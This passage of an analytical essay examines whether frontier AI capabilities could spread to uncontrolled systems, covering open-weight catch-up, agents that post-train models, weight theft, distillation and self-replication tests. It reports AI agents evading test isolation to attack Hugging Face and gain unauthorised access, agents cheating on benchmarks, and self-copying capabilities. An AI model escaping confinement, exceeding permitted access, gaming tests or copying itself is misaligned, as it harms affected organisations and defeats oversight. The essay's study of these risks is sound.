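However, people do improve open-weight models. One commenter on Dickson's second post described a model with fewer than two billion parameters that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of further training. Another, replying to his first post, noted that Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, and that by February 2025 anyone could cheaply train it to reason at length using only a thousand examples, which wasn't possible at release. This commenter concluded that policymakers should judge an open-weight model by what people might later get it to do, since no one can reverse its release.

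These improvements mostly used methods that better-funded developers had already shown to work. So a weaker version of Alexander's remark still seems right. People with open weights can follow the frontier, sometimes cheaply, but they generally can't go beyond it.

A proliferation-enabling capability would threaten even this weaker version. If a published or stolen model were good at AI research, it would give its holders something like a frontier laboratory's research staff, though not its data centres, and could help them find improvements that nobody had published.

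Alexander bases his forecast that the lead will last on the past several years, when open-weight models could contribute little to AI research. That record is weak evidence about a period in which models do much of the research. The lead may still last, since frontier developers will have research assistants at least as good as the open-weight models.

### Where attackers may have the advantage

Alexander's claim that defenders would have the advantage is important to his case, but he doesn't argue for it in detail. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on whether aligned AI could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world, is much less confident.

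Defenders are at a disadvantage partly because they have to obey the law. A security company can protect its clients' computers but has few powers over anybody else's. The police have to wait for a crime and stay within their own territory. A hostile AI could steal money, break into computers and manipulate people into working for it. Acting legally also gives defenders some advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, but the essay leaves open whether these are enough.

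Another reason is that defenders may have to succeed in every domain that is sufficient for takeover. The essay calls this the "single domain theorem", and it follows almost directly from the word "sufficient", since an attacker who wins in any one such domain defeats the whole defence. Adding layers of defence within a domain helps. If three independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, get through all three. But each additional domain gives the attacker another way to win. If there are five such domains and the defence of each has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A stronger defensive system can raise the chance of success in each domain, but a lead in general capability may not raise it equally in all of them.

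A lead is probably most useful in cybersecurity. CSIS reports that systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. If defenders find a flaw six months before attackers can, and people install the fix, the flaw stays fixed even after attackers catch up.

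The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, although it calls its ratings speculative. Even with a more capable model, defenders still have to manufacture and distribute vaccines to protect people from a virus. A lead in this domain may therefore mainly delay the danger, which is still useful if people use the time to build defences.

One reason to be less pessimistic, according to CSIS, is that an attacker has to make the weapon first. In one study, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model as well as the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did laboratory work, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate what current ones can do.

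Defenders can protect this physical barrier even without the better model. For example, they can require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. The United States issued a framework for such screening in 2023, but according to CSIS, an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Where such defences work, safety depends less on controlled systems staying ahead of uncontrolled ones.

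### When frontier systems escape control themselves

The argument also assumes that the leading systems are safer than those behind them. The incidents of 2026 make this harder to take for granted. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. No human had ordered the attack. The agents were trying to succeed at a cybersecurity test, and they worked around restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their websites or services.

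Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The companies blamed badly configured test environments that left the models connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake, and the model changed another company's internal systems.

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* (2026), by a manager at the security company Forescout, adds that in some incidents the developers had told the models they were working in a simulation. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target gives less cause for alarm about its aims than one that escapes the environment it was confined to. But in both kinds of incident the developer failed to enforce its limits on the model, so for a few days in July some of the world's most capable systems did not fully meet the definition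 of a controlled system.

This weakens the case for relying on frontier models as defenders. In Kokotajlo's scenario, they have access to intelligence data and a role in the armed forces. A system that evades its own developer's restrictions would be dangerous in that position. A large capability gap would increase the danger, since nobody else would have a system strong enough to restrain it.

There is still reason to keep uncontrolled systems from catching up. OpenAI could investigate what its agents had done, and both it and METR, an independent research organisation, published reports. Someone running a stolen copy would have no reason to investigate or publish anything. If a model sometimes escapes control when a well-funded company is trying to contain it, copies that nobody is trying to contain will probably cause more trouble.

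The incidents do show that the size of the gap is the wrong thing to protect. Developers could widen it by racing ahead, but they might then be unable to contain the more capable models they built. They could also narrow it by pausing. On the illustrative index, if developers stopped at 165 while outsiders continued from 160 at 15 points a year, the gap would close in four months, but outsiders would reach 165 no sooner than if developers had continued. If outsiders copied the model at 165 instead, they would reach that level immediately.

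In a pause, defenders give up the stronger systems they would have built. Dickson argues that a slowdown could therefore increase the risk from attacks that need only moderately capable AI. But unlike a pause, a proliferation-enabling capability brings forward the date at which uncontrolled systems become dangerous. The premise is more convincing as a claim about that date, namely that uncontrolled systems should not acquire a dangerous ability before people have a defence against it.

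A lead also gives power to whoever holds it. Dickson does not support regulating open-weight models today, and his 2026 post describes them as one of the few checks on frontier laboratories. He fears that without them, a small group with the first access to powerful AI could entrench itself for a long time, perhaps permanently. Alexander also values open weights, as the only way for people to own an AI outright instead of using one on a company's terms. The operator of a controlled system may have bad aims, so people who distrust the likely operators may reasonably want a smaller gap, even if that somewhat reduces safety.

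## Can current models help outsiders build powerful AI?

The argument's third premise is that a model can help outsiders narrow the gap. Current models can do much of the work of building an AI system, and in some tests they do nearly all of it. But most of the evidence comes either from frontier developers' own staff or from tests in which AI agents work alone. Neither kind of evidence applies easily to an outsider, who may have little money for chips and nobody to ask when something breaks.

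### What frontier developers report about their own work

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

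This measures activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less. As agents take over other tasks, the ones they do badly become the bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company started counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power than before.

The same problem affects Anthropic's figure that AI does 26% of the company's R&D with only high-level supervision. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be smaller if researchers were waiting for chips anyway, or larger if AI also sped up the other 74%.

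OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An outsider with less experience might not notice that an agent had gone wrong, or might not know what to tell it.

The agents are also expensive to run. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users use more than $7,000 a day.

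One of OpenAI's observations suggests that agents could help outsiders more than they help its own staff. Agents are particularly good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and fewer people now come to the office hours that several OpenAI teams set up for colleagues with broken experiments. Outsiders never had colleagues who could give them this help. However, OpenAI's agents were working on systems that its engineers had built and could repair.

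These reports are difficult for anyone else to check. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI R&D in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Outsiders could likewise benefit a great deal from a model that still needed their help.

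*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that almost all the empirical evidence on automated AI R&D depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. For instance, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but its 81-page account of Sol's safety testing did not mention this.

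The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's risk assessments include a category called "uncontrolled AI R&D". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed even the lower of its two warning lines in that category. The next year's edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), defines the category as a model appearing to share its developers' aims during development while secretly pursuing others. That is a risk to the developer, so a model could pass such a test and still be very good at helping someone train an unsupervised system.

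### Good engineering and poor research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding independent test so far. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

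The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

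The research was poor, however. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent.

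Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Five runs on two questions is still a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the result predates the newest models.

If these findings hold more widely, they suggest that AI won't soon make original discoveries about AI. They are weaker evidence that AI can't help outsiders catch up, because outsiders can mostly reuse proven methods, which makes most of their work engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites a test called CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

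How much this helps an outsider depends on how much of the frontier developers' knowledge is public. As leading developers publish less, outsiders have to rediscover more themselves, which takes the kind of judgement the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score.

### Agents that post-train other models

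Most tests of AI development measure how well an agent can steadily improve a known score. Of these, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closest to an outsider's situation. An agent receives a small base model (one straight from pre-training) and ten hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. It has to make the model as good as possible at one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and calling software functions. The agent has internet access but receives no starter code or training data. Each agent makes 28 attempts, one for each combination of four base models and seven tests.

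In one attempt, Opus 4.5 had to teach a model called Gemma 3 4B to program. It found training data online, removed examples that resembled the test, and started a training run that was far too long for the time available. It then cut the data to about a tenth, fixed a missing configuration file and trained again. After nine hours and twenty minutes, Gemma's score had risen from 0% to 37%. The agent's own computing cost $4.62.

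In March 2026, the best agent, using Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 out of 100 across all the attempts. The base models started at 7.5, and the versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1. However, the base models reached 18.1 without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement therefore came from getting the models to answer in the right format, which an outsider could do without changing any weights.

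Later agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares several newer models and describes its own software for organising the work. The software proposes training methods by drawing on a library of more than 300 research papers, and it changes one thing at a time so the agent can identify which changes helped.

| Agent's model | Weights | Software around the model | Score | Reported by |
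|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Open | OpenCode | 13.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | Claude Code | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Claude Code | 31.7 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Claude Code | 32.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | TrainExplorer | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |

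In March, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 9.3 points. In the newer comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by 4.3 points when both use general-purpose software. That lead comes entirely from function calling, where GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 94 and Kimi K3's scored 10. Kimi K3 did better on four of the other six tests. Better software for organising the work added 7.3 points to GLM-5.2's score, more than the difference between any two of the newer models in the table.

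On this evidence, an outsider who wanted help with post-training would gain little from switching to a closed model, and might gain more from better software. But the comparison doesn't include the latest closed models, such as Opus 5.5. The tasks were also small, so they may not reveal differences that matter in longer projects. On AutoLab's long research tasks, described earlier, the leading model was far ahead of every open-weight model.

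Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* that a weaker model can also learn this skill. They built 281 practice tasks from published research, had stronger models attempt them, and kept 324 of the best sessions. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model on those sessions, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 29.5.

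Those conditions were somewhat easier than the original ones because the agents had ready-made datasets and written guidance. GPT-5.5 also ran at medium reasoning effort, while GLM-5.2 ran at its maximum. Even so, the trained model more than doubled its own score.

Outsiders can therefore keep benefiting from a strong model's help after they lose access to it. The strong model may not need to be closed. Gao and colleagues count the open-weight GLM-5.2 as a frontier model, and the best result in their tests, 36.4, came from another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

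### A full post-training project

PostTrainBench requires a model that specializes in one test. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious project to train a model that was good at six things at once. Four agents running Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with eight chips. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could use public data but not help from other models, and nobody gave them research advice.

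The agents raised their model's score from 15.9 to 67.3 on the tests they could see, and from 9.2 to 48.2 on a second set they weren't told about. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 66.5 and 47.9. The gain on the second set makes it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted their model to the first.

The agents reached their results by combining known methods. They trained on examples of reasoning, used reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers), averaged one another's models, and then trained the result on its own best answers. All four settled on the same public dataset within an hour and tried few alternatives. Stronger models had originally generated much of the public data, so the agents benefited from distillation that others had already done.

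The agents' model matched Alibaba's on average. It was much better at tasks that take several actions but much worse at logic puzzles, where it scored 63 to Alibaba's 80. Alibaba has also released a version of its model that reasons at length before answering. This version scored 80.5 and 63.0 on the two sets, well above the agents' model on both.

The agents succeeded, but they spent four days producing something anyone could have downloaded for free, and a better version was also available. Their work therefore did not make the best uncontrolled system any more capable. In PostTrainBench, some agents broke the rules by submitting a finished model they had found online. For an outsider, using such a model would usually have been the sensible choice.

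The project does show that agents can competently carry out a whole post-training programme, but they may not be able to improve the *best* open-weight model. Its developer has already made the easy gains in post-training, probably using expert staff and its own AI agents. An agent would have to find an improvement that the developer had missed or chosen not to pursue.

Agents are most likely to manage this in a single narrow area. In PostTrainBench, one agent brought Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version of the model scored 67%. Google had to make its model good at many things, while the agent had to improve only one. Someone who wants an uncontrolled system for a particular purpose would also need to improve only one thing. An agent's help would make the system better at that task, even if it didn't make the system more capable in general.

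Outsiders would also have to watch for cheating by their AI agents. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect cheating and caught agents training on the test questions, which raises a model's score without making the model better. An outsider who relied on the agent's own report could spend weeks on improvements that did not exist.

### The cost of computing power

Even a perfect AI assistant can't supply chips. How much this matters depends on whether the outsider wants to train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one.

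Zhou and colleagues' project used 3,086 hours of chip time, which would cost about $10,800 at a typical rental price of $3.49 an hour. The agents cost another $1,074, for a total of about $11,800. Most of the improvement was cheap. The score reached 50 after about $1,100 and 60 after about $2,400, while the last six points cost roughly $8,000. A single attempt at PostTrainBench needs at most about $30 of chip time.

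The best open-weight models are large, and larger models cost more to train. The computing power needed to train on a given amount of data rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses at each step, so the same recipe would need around $108,000 of chip time for a model that used ten times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. Most individuals could not afford this, but a small company or an organised criminal group easily could.

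Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as noted earlier. At the same rental price, even $100 million would buy about 29 million chip-hours, more than 9,000 times what Zhou and colleagues used. That is enough to run 10,000 chips day and night for four months.

An AI helper can lower the computing cost of training by preventing failed runs, which waste chip time, and by suggesting more efficient methods. But even if a very good helper halved the computing power required, cutting the cost from $100 million to $50 million, nearly everyone who was priced out before would still be priced out. Models can also replace staff, but even a small group with all the staff it needed could not afford the computing power to train from scratch.

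A government or a large company may be able to afford the chips but lack people who know how to run a large training project. A frontier model's help could decide whether such a project succeeds. Many of these organisations would presumably supervise what they built, so they would be adding controlled systems. The premise therefore looks weak for building a model from scratch, except where a well-funded organisation intends to release its model or leave it unsupervised, but it is much stronger for adapting an existing model.

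### Why skill on tests may not help people

In all of these tests, the agent does the work, so the results don't show what happens when a person with limited expertise tries to use the model. Strong test results may not mean that the model would help such a person much. In biology, models that beat experts on written tests have turned out to be much less useful to beginners in a laboratory.

The evidence comes from the randomised trial mentioned in the previous section, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

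Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which rules out a very large benefit but not a moderately large one.

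The participants' records suggest some reasons. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals for another task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it shows people what to do with their hands. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

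Some of these obstacles disappear in AI development. The work requires no manual laboratory skills, and an agent can run the code itself instead of explaining it to a beginner. Mistakes also tend to show up quickly, as a crashed program or a low score. A person using today's agents to adapt a model may therefore make fuller use of the agents' abilities than Hong and colleagues' participants made of the models that helped them.

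Even with a model's help, the person still has to choose a worthwhile goal, notice when a result is too good to be true, and decide when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues found agents weak at the last of these, and OpenAI's experts often had to intervene in longer tasks. Beginners may be unable to steer the agents well enough, and people who already have the relevant skills may hardly need them, which would leave only a fairly small group in between who benefit a lot.

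### An experiment with outsiders

A randomised trial could measure this directly. The participants might be programmers who had never worked for a frontier developer. Each would have a few weeks to improve the same open-weight model, with the same amount of chip time. One group could use the best hosted frontier model as an assistant, and the other could use the best open-weight model. Both groups would have internet access. The researchers would then test the finished systems on questions the participants had not seen.

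Comparing those two groups would measure marginal uplift. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which made sense for their question. Here, a trial that compared a frontier model with no AI would greatly exaggerate what the model adds.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of participants with the open-weight assistant reached some target, and 40% of those with the frontier model did. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 356 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Scoring the finished systems on a scale, instead of counting successes and failures, would reduce the number of participants needed.

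Chip time would be affordable for a trial of small projects. If each of the 712 participants used ten hours of it, as in PostTrainBench, the total would be about $21,000, although paying the participants would cost far more. If each participant ran a project as large as Zhou and colleagues', the chip time alone would cost $7.7 million. A trial in which participants built frontier models from scratch would be far too expensive.

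A cheaper first step would be a test without human participants. Researchers could repeat Zhou and colleagues' project with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 instead of Opus 5.5, keeping everything else the same. Each run would cost roughly $12,000, and several runs with each model would show whether the frontier model's lead affects the systems that agents can build.

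## Can frontier models be copied?

Copying a frontier model avoids the cost of training one, which almost nobody can afford. A thief who steals the weights and can run them has a system as capable as the original. Distillation, which trains another model on the original's outputs, doesn't require a break-in but produces only a partial copy. A model might also copy itself without human help.

Outsiders may be able to copy a model without its help, for example when the developer has poor security and the model is useless for breaking into networks. The claim about proliferation-enabling capabilities concerns only the help a model gives, so it matters how much of the work the model did and how much people could have done without it.

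### Stealing the weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy, describes how someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards or train it to be better at something harmful, as anyone can with a published model. The thief does not necessarily get the developer's unpublished research ideas, which the paper counts as equally sensitive. Without those ideas, building the next model would be harder.

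Insiders, as well as outside hackers, could steal or leak a model's weights. An employee might publish them because they believe everyone should have access to the technology, or a foreign government might pressure a researcher who goes home for a visit. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers give access to the weights only to staff who need it, and use several layers of defence so that a single failure doesn't expose them.

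They want this security to stop well-funded terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders, but they consider it implausible that companies could keep out the most capable states. Keeping them out could take years of extreme effort and would drive away much of the workforce. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. A later section covers the security levels that developers' own safety policies set for weights.

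Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about a rival superpower stealing a model than about the public release of one that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are more likely than states to use such a model for a biological attack. The distinction also matters for proliferation, because a state that stole a model and supervised its use would still control it, even if the original developer objected.

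AI models are getting better at hacking, which probably increases the risk that outsiders will steal them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

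Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intrusions the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, though people still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had taken. Anthropic says that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

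In these cases the attackers took things like mailboxes, customer records and a drone company's software. A frontier developer presumably guards its weights much better than most companies guard their email, so the cases are good evidence that more people can now attempt a serious theft, but weaker evidence that they could succeed against a frontier developer. The size of the weights would not necessarily stop them. One group took more than a terabyte from a technology company, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

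It is less clear that the helper has to be a frontier model. Anthropic says that the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The company also says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may be why the attackers used other models. But those models may also have been good enough. If so, the earlier example of a weak model helping to steal the strongest one may be realistic. An insider who already has access to the weights might not need a model's help.

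### Learning from a model's answers

To distil a model, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They could then reuse the examples without querying o1 again.

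A teacher model can supply reasoning, grades and practice tasks as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave the student model a method to imitate. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other developers have used teacher models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

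The student mainly gains the skills that the questions cover. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser accused groups based mainly in China of copying US models on an industrial scale. The adviser conceded, however, that these groups could not replicate the models' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. Reuters reached the same conclusion. The researchers in Shanghai also warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

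Anthropic says that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since answers about programming contain few examples of refusing dangerous requests. Any filters that run alongside the teacher remain on its developer's machines. The student's developer can add new limits, but these may be quite different. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write answers that avoided politically sensitive subjects, probably so that its own models would learn to do the same.

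### How much large-scale distillation is going on?

Lawfare reports that in February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it wanted, according to Anthropic |
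|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools, programming, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, using and coordinating tools |

This comes to nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent similar requests aimed at the same few skills. It traced the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests.

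On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models, and said the Chinese government "likely" knew. According to ThePrint, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and linked the largest to Alibaba.

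China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a similar claim, that the US company Thinking Machines used several other models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

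Much of this dispute is about whether the companies did anything wrong, which doesn't affect how far distillation narrows the gap. The Reuters investigation is the best independent evidence that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from US models had spread from academic experiments into industry. But these documents cannot confirm Anthropic's figures or the claims about particular companies.

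The figures also don't measure how much the student models improved. Anthropic can count requests but can't see what a customer does with the answers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle this, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results.

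Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it sells the models it says others are copying and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are, and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. The second point seems right, since the student model still has to be trained, but it doesn't show how many chips a distiller saves.

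If the allegations are broadly correct, some of what the best open-weight models can do came from closed ones. Moonshot and Z.AI, two of the six companies the agencies named, made Kimi K3 and the GLM models, which came close to closed models in the post-training tests described in the previous section.

### What the teacher contributes

With distillation, it is hard to separate a model being copied from a model helping to make the copy. The teacher model produces the training material, so it does some of the work whether or not it has any particular skill at building AI. A model that writes good programs can teach programming even if it would be very bad at planning a training run. When the teacher also designs tasks and grades answers, it does part of an AI developer's job.

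People still have to get access to the teacher model, decide which skills to copy, find a suitable student model and pay for its training. AI agents could take over some of this work. The agents in the previous section had to find or make training data when they post-trained small models, and a model other than the teacher could do that job.

A more capable teacher model has more to teach, as long as the student model can learn it. Distillers seem to act on this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. This supports the view that frontier models are most useful to outsiders, at least for copying capabilities.

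However, distillers can learn only from models they can query, so outsiders cannot distil a model before its release, though they might steal it. A developer can also close suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware reports that distillers have bought records of other people's conversations with the models. Distillers can also keep using the answers they collected before losing access.

Like a model stolen by a state, a student model is an uncontrolled system only if nobody supervises it, for instance because its developer has published the weights.

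### Models that copy themselves

If a controlled frontier model copied itself and nobody could stop the copy, the whole capability gap would close. The claim that proliferation-enabling capabilities matter most for the most capable models applies most directly to self-copying, because the model doing the copying is also the one being copied.

The UK AI Security Institute tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks. The tasks cover the main steps a model would have to take: obtaining its weights and computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud company.

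On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and outside the tests a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

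Success on separate tasks can be misleading. If copying took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Retrying failed steps would improve its odds, but each attempt would also give someone another chance to notice. The institute's 60% is an average over tasks, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk.

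The institute's results also end in the third quarter of 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents showed some of the skills that self-copying requires, but a model that can escape from a test may still be unable to install its own weights elsewhere.

A model that can copy itself will not necessarily try to. When the institute published its report, there was no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to copy itself. But a person could instruct a model to do so and supply whatever it lacked, such as a bank account or a rented server. That would be closer to ordinary theft, with the model helping from inside the company.

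### What it takes to run a copy

Outsiders need chips to run a copy, however they obtain it. Suppose a stolen model takes up a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the whole model would take at least 13 chips, or 16 if they come in servers of eight. At the previous section's rental price of $3.49 an hour per chip, running one copy on 16 chips would cost about $56 an hour.

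Many groups and some individuals could afford to run a copy. Somebody who needed 100 hours of the model's help would pay about $5,600, and one copy can usually answer several people at the same time. Running a thousand copies would require 16,000 chips and cost about $490 million a year. A distilled model is often smaller than the original and therefore cheaper to run.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will come to depend on how many chips it has as well as how capable its AI is. They propose treating advanced chips rather like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each chip, inspectors would check that the chips were still in place, and the chips could shut down if somebody moved them to an unauthorised country.

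*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controls on both chips and weights to stop what it calls rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Neither control is expected to hold back a superpower. For that, the strategy relies on deterrence, in which each superpower knows that its rivals could sabotage any AI project that threatened them.

The paper aims both controls at the same actors, but they would not restrain all of those actors equally. Part of its case for chip controls is a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for AI models and their scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a group without many chips can't build a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that the group can't use a stolen one, because the developer has already supplied the computing power for training. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the group could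 run and how much further it could train them.

They would therefore most restrain a pariah state that wanted thousands of automated workers, or an organisation that wanted to compete with frontier developers at AI research. A group with 16 chips could do neither, though it could use its one copy as an assistant while adapting an open-weight model.

Other uses, such as getting advice on making a weapon, need very little computing power. A fraudster might want to write convincing messages to a few chosen victims, and a hacker might want to find a flaw in one program. A single copy of the model could be enough for any of these uses.

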